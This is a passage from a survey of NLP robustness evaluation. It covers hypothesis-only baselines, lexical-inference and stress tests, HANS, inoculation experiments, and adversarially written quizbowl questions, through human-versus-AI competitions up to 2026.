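The stronger models of early 2026 resisted distractors well in at least one setting. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy, while the smaller Qwen3-32B fell 26 percentage points from 76.7 percent. In a control experiment, Qwen3-32B still scored 75.7 percent on equally long problems without distractor rules, so length did not cause the drop. None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026.

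## Expert-built test sets for natural language inference

Jia and Liang suspected that reading systems were matching words, and they built a test to check. In 2018 and 2019, other groups did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. They built challenge sets, which are test sets that experts design to check one or a few specific abilities. Their suspicion came from a discovery about the training data.

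### Answering without the premise

Most inference systems of the time were trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. MultiNLI, the later collection, has 392,702 training pairs, with premises from ten genres such as fiction and telephone speech. For both collections, online workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9 percent of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35 percent.

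The classifier relied on patterns in how workers wrote hypotheses. To contradict a premise, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because many SNLI premises are captions of dog photos. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal", and neutral ones often added a purpose, which made them longer. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed example and a neutral example that ended "to catch a stick".

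Gururangan and colleagues then split the test data into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The systems probably relied on the same giveaways as the classifier. They must also have used the premise, since the classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition. Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem, because it can create new shortcuts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

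Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one of them, their hypothesis-only network scored 86.6 percent, while the best published system, which used both sentences, scored 80.6. They recommended that everyone report this baseline, and researchers still use it, as *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) does for a new Hebrew dataset. The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on data from three such models, and that a classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on another model's sentences than on SNLI.

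### Replacing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested whether systems knew how common words relate to each other. They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced a single word or short noun phrase, changing, for example, "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar". Because SNLI treats the two sentences as descriptions of the same event, they contradict each other. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term gives an entailment.

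A program generated the pairs from word lists. It discarded odd results, such as "Michael Syria" from "Michael Jordan", by checking whether the new word and its neighbour occurred together in Wikipedia. Three workers then checked each pair. The final set has 8,193 pairs. Every replacement word also appears in SNLI's training data, so no system could fail merely because a word was new to it. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1 percent, compared with 87.7 percent on SNLI's test set.

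| System | Design | SNLI test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Matches up words in the two sentences, ignores word order | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual encoder | Recurrent network, processes each sentence separately | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | Recurrent network, also matches up words | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | ESIM with word relations from WordNet | 88.6% | 83.5% |

These totals can mislead because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4 percent, better than any system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set for training or as a main test.

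ESIM's accuracy varied widely with the type of word swapped. It was right on 96.1 percent of pairs that swapped colours, 25.4 percent of those that swapped countries and 21.0 percent of those that swapped ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th". Its accuracy also depended heavily on how often the two words had appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data. It scored 40.2 percent on word pairs with no such examples, 70.6 percent on those with one to four, and 98.5 percent on those with a hundred or more. ESIM evidently had to learn which words exclude each other almost one pair at a time.

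### Stress tests

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 MultiNLI pairs that a leading network had misclassified and sorted them by apparent cause. The most common cause, at 29 percent, was word overlap. The network tended to answer "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. Naik and colleagues then wrote programs to generate large numbers of pairs for six causes.

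For three of the tests, Naik and colleagues added a tautology, a statement that is always true. If a premise p entails a hypothesis h, then p also entails "h and T", where T is the tautology. Contradictory and neutral pairs keep their labels too, so a program can alter every pair in the development data without anyone relabelling it. They ran six systems on the resulting data. The table gives the systems' lowest and highest accuracy on pairs from the same genres as the training data. Guessing would score 33 percent.

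| Test | What the program does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | Nothing | 63.5–74.2% |
| Antonyms | Replaces a word with its opposite ("I love" / "I hate the Cinderella story") | 6.3–36.4% |
| Numbers | Changes a quantity or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2–31.3% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4% |
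| Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.0–63.7% |
| Spelling | Swaps two letters or substitutes a neighbouring key | 51.1–68.3% |

The antonym scores are low because every pair in that test consists of two nearly identical sentences that contradict each other, and the systems usually answered "entailment". Most errors on the numbers test were of the same kind. Annotators checked a sample of 100 number problems and found 98 percent of them trivial.

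Annotators agreed with 91 percent of the program's labels on the number problems but 86 percent on the antonyms, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always produce a contradiction. These labeling errors are far too few to explain the systems' scores.

Naik and colleagues chose the stress tests by looking at what one network got wrong. That network had the highest score on the ordinary test and the lowest on four of the six stress tests. Its low scores are partly a result of how the tests were chosen, so they are weak evidence that it was worse than the others overall.

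### HANS and its three heuristics

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is the best-known of these challenge sets. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed that systems relied on three rules of thumb that usually work, and wrote sentences for which each rule gives the wrong answer.

Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The heuristic therefore predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor", which is wrong because the premise is passive and the actor did the paying. It also predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", which is correct, so success on that pair would not show that a system had understood the passive.

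Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" ends with "the actor danced", so it would entail that the actor danced. But the subject of "danced" is the doctor, and "near the actor" only describes where the doctor was, so the actor may not have danced.

The constituent heuristic treats a run of words from a sentence as entailed only when it forms a complete grammatical unit. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "the artist slept" is a complete clause, but "if" makes it a condition, so the sentence does not assert that the artist slept. If the sentence began with "because" instead, it would entail that the artist slept. To get both cases right, a system has to account for how the introductory word affects the clause after it.

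Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, they found 1,004 and 58. In about half of the 261 exceptions, the premise had a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a system could label them correctly with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

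HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it does not. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a system could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd. The labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", which covers both neutral and contradictory pairs.

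The four systems tested were all trained on MultiNLI, and each scored at least 93 percent on pairs where a heuristic gives the right answer. The table shows their scores on pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| System | MultiNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
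| SPINN (uses grammatical trees) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Online workers were right on 76 percent of its examples and three linguists on 97 percent. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75 percent) and non-entailment (77 percent), so they were not following the heuristics.

### What an expert can and cannot find

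A breaker in the 2017 contest looked for anything that would make a system fail, and might use a construction only once. The designer of a challenge set starts with a hypothesis about the system and writes many items to test it. The contest had too few negation pairs to show how well any system handled negation, whereas if a system fails 500 of 1,000 items, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 47 to 53 percent. HANS also includes matching pairs on which the heuristic being tested gives the right answer, so a low score on the other pairs cannot be due to a general inability to do the task.

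A thousand sentences built from one template, differing only in their nouns and verbs, show very precisely how a system handles that pattern, but they provide much less evidence about how it handles passives or conditionals in ordinary prose.

Experts also find only the errors they think to look for. The causes that Naik and colleagues turned into tests accounted for 57 percent of the mistakes they had read. Another 26 percent had no obvious cause, so nobody could write a test for them. Contest breakers didn't need a theory of why systems fail. They thought of putting the grade "A+" after a hostile review, which a list of grammatical templates would be unlikely to include.

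An expert can also predict a failure correctly but be wrong about its cause. Naik and colleagues expected that adding "and false is not true" to the hypothesis would push systems towards "contradiction", because "not" is common in contradictions. Accuracy fell, but the additional errors were "neutral" answers. Apparently the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and this mattered more than the negation.

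### Missing examples or missing ability

A system may fail a challenge set only because its training data contained nothing like the test. For example, a test might add "and true is true" to a sentence, which ordinary writers don't do. If training on a few such examples would fix the problem, the failure comes from a gap in the data and is little evidence of what that kind of system can learn.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a system fails a challenge set. They take a system trained on the ordinary data, train it further on a small number of challenge examples, and test it on new examples of both kinds. If it does well on both, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the system itself has a weakness. If the ordinary score falls, this suggests that the challenge set follows a pattern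 that conflicts with the ordinary data.

They tried this with ESIM and Decomposable Attention on five of the stress tests, and with two reading comprehension systems, BiDAF and QANet, on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences.

| Challenge set | Challenge score after further training | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | Over 90% of the gap closed by 100 examples (ESIM) | About the same |
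| Spelling, length | Little change | About the same |
| Numbers | Whole gap closed by 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (Decomposable Attention) | Fell substantially |
| Distractor sentences | Over 60% of the gap closed by 400 examples (BiDAF) | Fell by 7% |

ESIM almost certainly hadn't learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80 percent of the number problems. For instance, 35 percent of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those were neutral. In ordinary MultiNLI, workers often used these phrases in contradictions, which may be why the ordinary score fell. On the distractor sentences, the reading systems probably learned to ignore the end of the passage, as Jia and Liang's retrained system had.

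An experiment by Naik and colleagues shows a similar weakness in the tautology results. They retrained a simple recurrent network on pairs with "and false is not true" added, and its score on the negation test rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent, almost as high as on ordinary pairs. When the test used "and green is not red" instead, the network scored 49.0 percent, because it had learned to disregard only the first phrase. So when training on a small number of examples closes the gap, neither the original failure nor the later success proves whether a model has the ability being tested.

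A score that does not improve is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that ESIM's spelling scores did not improve even when it had access to individual letters, and they took this as a sign of a deeper weakness. But the doses were small by design, and a larger one might have worked. The length test was hardly a challenge for ESIM, which scored only 2.5 percent lower on it than on ordinary pairs. The method also cannot handle a set in which every item has the same label, such as the antonym test, because a system would just learn to give that label.

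McCoy and colleagues had added far more examples to the training data, 30,000 new sentences built like those in HANS, or about 8 percent of its size. BERT and ESIM then scored almost 100 percent on HANS and slightly better than before on MultiNLI, so both could learn the distinctions. Decomposable Attention still got only 26 percent of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, the clearest case in these studies of a failure caused by a system's design. It ignores word order, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" are the same input to it, and no amount of training could change that.

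To test whether BERT had just memorised the templates, they left some sentence types out of the extra training data. BERT then scored 100 percent on pairs that swapped subject and object, one of the omitted types. It scored zero on passives that the premise entails, probably because every passive in the extra data had the opposite label. It also improved on other researchers' test of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", from 28 to 73 percent on short sentences but only from 26 to 33 percent on long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but it still used shortcuts where the new examples allowed them.

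### A hundred copies of the same system

BERT's low HANS scores came from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained it on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which picks the label. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MultiNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the sentence pairs on average. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

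The training data evidently supports several strategies about equally well, and chance determines which one a copy learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the 100 copies into two groups. One used syntax with some success on the overlap pairs, and the other treated sentences much like bags of words. The groups occupy separate low-error regions, so gradually changing the weights of a copy in one group to match those of a copy in the other would produce worse systems in between.

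A failure on one trained copy is therefore weak evidence about the design. Most of the networks in the 2017 contest were single copies, so some of the small differences between them may have come from the random numbers used in training.

Results still vary between training runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), three ordinary training runs of BERT averaged 9.5 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The best method for discouraging shortcuts raised the average to 55.5 percent, but the standard deviation also rose, to 18.5 points.

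### Scores of later models

Large language models do much better on HANS, usually without any special training for the task. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS and 91 percent on MultiNLI, while BERT models they trained scored 52 and 84 percent. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87 percent but lowered its MultiNLI score to 75 percent. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where similar-looking sentences often differ in meaning, but lowers accuracy elsewhere.

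Some of the heuristics still cause more errors than others. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of the non-entailed examples, GPT-4 correctly labeled all the overlap pairs, 73.5 percent of the subsequence pairs and 80.0 percent of the constituent pairs. When asked to reason step by step, it improved to 94.0 percent on the constituent pairs but fell to 61.3 percent on the subsequence pairs.

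Like Naik and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues added phrases to MultiNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent. The drop probably overstates the problem, because two of the six phrases, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", are not tautologies. A premise can entail a hypothesis without also entailing one of these added claims, so "neutral" would sometimes be a defensible answer.

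Smaller models still have trouble. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. They correctly labeled between 39 and 50 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs, depending on the model and training method. On a newer inference test built around negation, *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the task reliably, while Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave nearly every pair the same label.

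Nobody appears to have published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026, or any recent scores on the original sets of Glockner and colleagues and Naik and colleagues. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, a related paper from late 2025, tests whether models follow the grammar of sentences with nested clauses or guess from what is plausible. On the hard questions about plausible sentences at a high level of complexity, a Claude model answered 18.0 percent correctly, and 58.8 percent when it could reason first.

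## Trivia questions written to defeat quizbowl systems

In *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), trivia enthusiasts wrote questions for quizbowl, a team quiz popular at American schools and universities. A tool showed them, as they typed, which words a model was relying on, whereas the experts who built challenge sets for inference had to guess this in advance.

### How quizbowl works

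In quizbowl, a moderator reads a question aloud to two teams, and any player who knows the answer can buzz in and interrupt. Each question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, which writers arrange from hardest to easiest. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes a question about *King Lear* that might begin with a minor character and end by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. A right answer earns 10 points. If a player interrupts with a wrong answer, the team usually loses 5 points and can't answer again on that question.

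Quizbowl questions give the hard clues first, so a player who needs only a third of the paragraph knows more about the subject than one who needs all of it. If a question about Paris began with "this capital of France", the player with the fastest reactions would win. Researchers can therefore measure how early a machine finds the answer as well as whether it is right at the end. Players also have to judge how sure they are, because they lose points if they guess too early and the question if they wait too long.

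### Why ordinary questions are easy for machines

Writers put clues that few people know early in a question, but these may be easy for a program. Wallace and colleagues give a question on Puccini's *Madama Butterfly* that opens with the aria "Un Bel Di". Most people don't memorise the songs in every opera, but a simple program can store the phrase with its answer. The word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program can answer any question containing it with a single if-then rule.

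By 2017, machines were beating good players. A system called QANTA, short for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity", beat a team of students 260–215 in an exhibition match at that year's national high school championship, according to UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017). Later that year, a system from Studio Ousia beat a team of experts 475–200. On ordinary questions, the Ousia system did well in the first half of each question, where the clues are difficult for people. Human accuracy rose mostly in the second half.

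### The writing interface

As the writer types a question, the interface updates the model's top five guesses. If the top guess is right, the interface marks the point in the text where the model first got it. It also highlights the words that contributed most to the guess. The writer tries to make the model answer wrongly, or to delay its first right answer as long as possible, while keeping the question answerable for people. Breakers in the 2017 contest had much less information, since they saw only each system's answers to a fixed set of sentences.

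In the first round, writers wrote questions to defeat a retrieval system, which searches for stored text that shares words with the question. In the second, the target was either a retrieval system or a recurrent neural network that chose among about 25,000 possible answers. The second-round models learned from about 110,000 old quizbowl questions.

For the retrieval system, the interface highlights the words that matched stored text. For the neural network, it estimates how much the model's confidence in its guess would fall if a word were missing:

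importance of word i = (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here f is the probability the network gives to its guess, and vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the network. The term ∂f/∂vᵢ is a list of slopes that measure how fast f changes as each of those numbers changes. The dot means multiplying each number by its slope and adding the results.

Suppose a word were represented by only two numbers, 2 and −1, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.05. Its importance would be 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15, so removing the word should lower the probability by about 15 percentage points. This is an estimate because the formula treats removing a word as setting its numbers to zero and assumes that the slopes stay constant as the numbers change.

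Goodfellow and colleagues used slopes of this kind to change the pixels of an image. In the quizbowl interface, a person uses the slopes only to see where to edit, then finds new wording that still makes sense.

### Rewriting a question about Brahms

Wallace and colleagues describe a writer who chose Johannes Brahms as the answer. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answers correctly after the word "composer". The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and replaces it with a description of him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The new sentence also names the theme and says that Ignaz Pleyel may have written it, and the system now guesses Chopin.

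The writer then adds that the composer turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" while spending the summer in Tutzing. The system recognises the title and answers correctly again. When the writer gives the title in its original German, the system fails.

The first successful edit requires a player to identify Pohl from his job or to know the story some other way. The second translates a familiar clue, which defeats a program that matches words, but the clue is still easy for anyone who knows a little German.

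An edit can also introduce a mistake. In a question about conic sections, a writer removed the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" and described the cone with the formula one-third πr² times height. The system changed its answer to "sphere". The formula gives a cone's volume, but the question calls it the area. Human players may overlook the error, and the interface could not detect it.

Replacing the highlighted phrases did not always fool the model. A writer working on a question about the politician Huey Long replaced one highlighted phrase after another, for instance describing Charles Coughlin as a Catholic priest and radio host instead of naming him. The neural network still answered "Huey Long", and the writer gave up and submitted the question. The rules allowed this, so the collection includes some questions that the model answered correctly.

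Several writers said in interviews that the interface was most useful for exposing stock clues, which many earlier questions had used. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model answered immediately. Wallace and colleagues do not report a comparison with people who wrote without the highlights, so it is unclear how much the highlights helped writers who could already see the model's guesses.

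### Checking the questions on people

The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. To find out whether the questions were just badly written or too hard, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 from the national high school championship and read them all to intermediate and expert players.

| | Questions written against a model | Championship questions |
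|---|---|---|
| Players' accuracy | 89.7% | 84.2% |
| Share of the question still unread when they answered | 41.6% | 28.3% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but the difference in timing probably is not (p = 0.0047). So the new questions were, if anything, easier for people, possibly because writers replaced obscure names with descriptions that a person can reason from. The check covered only 5 percent of the collection, though players at a later event found several hundred more of the questions about as difficult as ordinary ones.

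### Which systems the questions fooled

Wallace and colleagues also tested a deep averaging network that the question writers had not seen. Like Cho's Strawman in the 2017 contest, it averages the numbers that represent the words. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1 percent on ordinary ones to 32.4 percent on those from the first round. When the systems had seen only the first quarter of a question, they got about 10 percent right on either kind. The difference appeared in the middle third, where players most often interrupt.

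The answers were not much rarer than usual. On average, each had appeared in 14.9 training questions, compared with 16.9 for answers to ordinary test questions.

Questions written against the retrieval system also fooled both neural networks, but those written against the recurrent network hardly affected the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that names explain the difference. They measured the share of a question's names that had also appeared in training questions with the same answer. It was 0.46 for ordinary questions, 0.44 for those written against the recurrent network, and 0.35 for those written against the retrieval system. To defeat the retrieval system, a writer has to remove the words it can look up, and the neural networks had learned to rely on many of the same names.

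A neural network can fail even when a question still contains the names that point to its answer. The recurrent network linked the *World Economic Herald*, a Chinese newspaper, to Tiananmen Square. It stopped giving that answer when a writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. An unfamiliar clue usually has little effect on a search engine, which can still match the newspaper's name. Similarly, in Jia and Liang's attacks on reading systems, sentences that exploited word matching transferred well to other systems, but strings tuned to one network transferred poorly.

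### The live matches

The Studio Ousia system, which combined a neural network, a search engine and a database of facts, lost 300 to 30 to a team of national-level players in a live match of 40 questions. The question writers had targeted the retrieval system rather than Studio Ousia's. In 2017, Studio Ousia's system had beaten a different expert team, which Wallace and colleagues considered comparable, by 475 to 200. A single match measures ability only roughly, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to luck.

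At a second event, seven human teams played several models on more than 400 questions written against the neural network. The teams ranged from high school players to *Jeopardy!* champions, and they won every match, though some of the weaker teams had close games. The questions hardly affected the retrieval-based models, which also lost, so the strength of the human players must account for part of the result.

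### Six types of difficulty

Wallace and colleagues read the editing history of 100 randomly chosen questions and sorted them by what made them hard. Some questions fit more than one type, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Type | Share | Example clue | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | A "self-inflicted method of death" | Suicide | Arthur Miller |
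| Novel clue | 26% | A critic praised this play for getting the price of eggs right | *The Little Foxes* | – |
| Multi-step reasoning | 25% | A building dedicated to this man was the site of the "I Have A Dream" speech | Abraham Lincoln | Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Combining familiar clues | 15% | He died at the Battle of the Thames, and his brother was Tenskwatawa | Tecumseh | Battle of Tippecanoe |
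| Misleading answer type | 7% | An editor inserted him into the film *Contact* | Bill Clinton | Don Cheadle |
| Logic and calculation | 5% | 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae | 450 | Battle of Thermopylae |

Most of these errors fit a system that associates phrases with answers. The training data described suicide as "the taking of one's own life", and the model did not match this to the new wording. It may have chosen Arthur Miller because he wrote *Death of a Salesman*. In the Lincoln question, "I Have A Dream" is so strongly associated with King that a system has to ignore the association and identify the building in the clue. The Clinton question later mentions his saxophone performance on television, which was in the training data, but by then the film clue had suggested an actor.

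Novel clues, by contrast, mainly test whether a fact was in the training data. Nobody could identify *The Little Foxes* from the price of eggs without having read the criticism or something about it, however well they understood the sentence. A system could overcome this part of the difficulty by training on more text, without getting better at reasoning or paraphrase. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these clues are easy to write and less interesting linguistically, though they make the collection more varied. With a sample of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for their share is about 18 to 35 percent.

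### A method that needs good writers

A quizbowl writer has to know the subject, judge what other players will know, and order the clues by difficulty. The writers in this study came from a community that already wrote tournament questions this way, and prizes for questions used in the live matches also motivated them. One of those interviewed, Jordan Brownstein, was a national champion.

Wallace and colleagues write that the method should work for other tasks that have a pool of talented authors who write with specific goals, but few tasks do. No comparable group of hobbyists writes sentence pairs for natural language inference, and researchers who wanted reading comprehension questions written to fool a model mostly hired crowdworkers.

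The number of skilled writers also limits how many questions a project can collect. A later Maryland project paid experienced writers $5 per question, had editors review each one, and ended up with 243.

*A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (Liu, 2024) describes an improved writing tool that also shows similar existing questions, recommends countries that the data seldom covers, and marks words that a moderator might mispronounce. An optional game mode awards points for fooling the machine. In one example, Liu, a high school student, makes a clue require more steps by replacing the title *The Tender Land* with a reference to a 1954 opera inspired by James Agee's book on Southern sharecroppers. The player has to identify the book, then the opera, then its composer, Aaron Copland.

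The only test of the tool used ten questions that Liu wrote. The machine answered all ten correctly by the end of each question, although the first sentences of two had fooled it. With so few questions and no comparison, the test shows that the tool runs but not that it helps anyone write harder questions.

### From GPT-4 to the 2024 matches

In May 2019, four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat a Maryland system by 190 to 160 in a quizbowl match. One of them, Roger Craig, told Carroll that the system sometimes failed on "squishy questions" that required lateral thinking. Students entered a GPT-based system in 2021, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, the organisers' history of these events.

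The original questions are much easier for large language models than they were for the 2018 systems. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 80 percent of them correctly after only 60 percent of the clues. GPT-4 may have memorized some of the answers, because Wallace and colleagues had put the questions online years before. It also learned from far more text than the 2018 systems, so many clues that were new to them would not have been new to GPT-4.

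Sung and colleagues therefore collected new questions, this time written against GPT-3.5. Their interface showed the model's guess and confidence after every sentence, and they asked writers to prevent the model from answering correctly until at least the next-to-last sentence. One question had the answer "three". The interface showed that GPT-3.5 could answer a clue about the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic, so an editor rewrote the start of the question.

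The new questions also fooled stronger models that the writers had not targeted:

| Share of the question revealed | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| 100% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

The models did best on questions containing distinctive names, even obscure ones such as that of a protein associated with telomeres. They did worse when a question described a piece of music without giving its title. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston" to a question about Alice Walker that mentioned Walker's trip to Hurston's home town. The 2018 model had similarly answered "Martin Luther King Jr." to a question about Lincoln.

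The models were also worse than people at deciding when to interrupt. In an offline test, people were more than 50 percent likely to interrupt at a point where their answer was right, while the models stayed below 45 percent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also interrupted with wrong answers much more often than human teams. This is partly because Sung and colleagues tuned the threshold for interrupting on ordinary questions, where a confident guess is more likely to be right. But the models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy.

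GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 live games against human teams across the three sites of QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. GPT-4 won 9 of 18, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, won 3 of 20. The best human teams answered more questions correctly than any model, but most teams were not that good.

### Playing with the machines

In 2025 the Maryland organisers put people and machines on the same teams instead of against each other. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analyses two tournaments from that June, in which 23 experienced players chose teammates from 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI teammate could interrupt questions on its own, but the humans could mute it. A team that answered correctly got a three-part bonus question. Its human players answered this first by themselves, then again after seeing two AI suggestions.

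On the bonus parts, the human players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7 percent for the final answers. People were still better at knowing when to interrupt. They were wrong on 20.0 percent of their interruptions, while the AI systems were wrong on 29.4 percent. When a clue described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence instead of the correct answer, Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

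The organisers had asked for questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, with themes such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues counted a question as harder for one side if that side's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower. By this measure, only 11 percent of the bonus questions were harder for the AI systems, while 45 percent were harder for people. The writers were also supposed to make the bonus questions challenging for people, so defeating machines was not their only aim. Even so, the result is very different from 2018, when writers could make questions much harder for machines without making them harder for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a metric for such comparisons.

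Some of the writers' tricks still worked. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question about rhythms and themes in Clara Schumann's music. Human players often waited for more clues, while AI systems confidently answered "Franz Liszt" or "Frédéric Chopin". In Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, Sung said that AI systems are good at questions full of names and places but have trouble with very indirect descriptions.

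Carroll reported that on another recent set of quizbowl questions, Maryland's system was right 70 percent of the time and people were right about 55 percent of the time. Jordan Boyd-Graber, who leads the QANTA project and worked on the 2018 study, said the computer is now more accurate than good human players.

### The 2026 contest

For the June 2026 contest, QANTA added images such as maps and paintings to the clues and again offered $5 for each accepted question that was hard for AI but answerable by experts. No results from the matches with human players have turned up. On QANTA's leaderboard for the computer entries, the best systems answered about 89 percent of the bonus parts correctly.

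The entry with the highest overall score came from Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*. It used GPT-4.1-mini to decide when to interrupt. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost half a point, so if p is the probability of being right, the expected gain from answering is

p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above one third. Waiting for another clue may be better still, so a sensible player would often want more certainty. Das and Provath made the system wait until the model's confidence reached at least 90 percent, because less confident guesses were often unstable.

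Even under this rule, only 72.5 percent of the model's answers were right, so it was still overconfident. It tended to interrupt on vague clues, confuse closely related answers, and rely on a number or measurement that fit several answers. Das and Provath reduced the last kind of error by instructing the model not to raise its confidence because of a number unless the question also gave a name, a formula or several other clues that agreed with it.

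GPT-4.1-mini was a small, inexpensive model by mid-2026, and running it on all the interruptible questions cost 14 cents. Nobody appears to have published scores for the strongest models of December 2026 on either the 2018 questions or the newer ones.

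## Reading-comprehension datasets written against a fixed model

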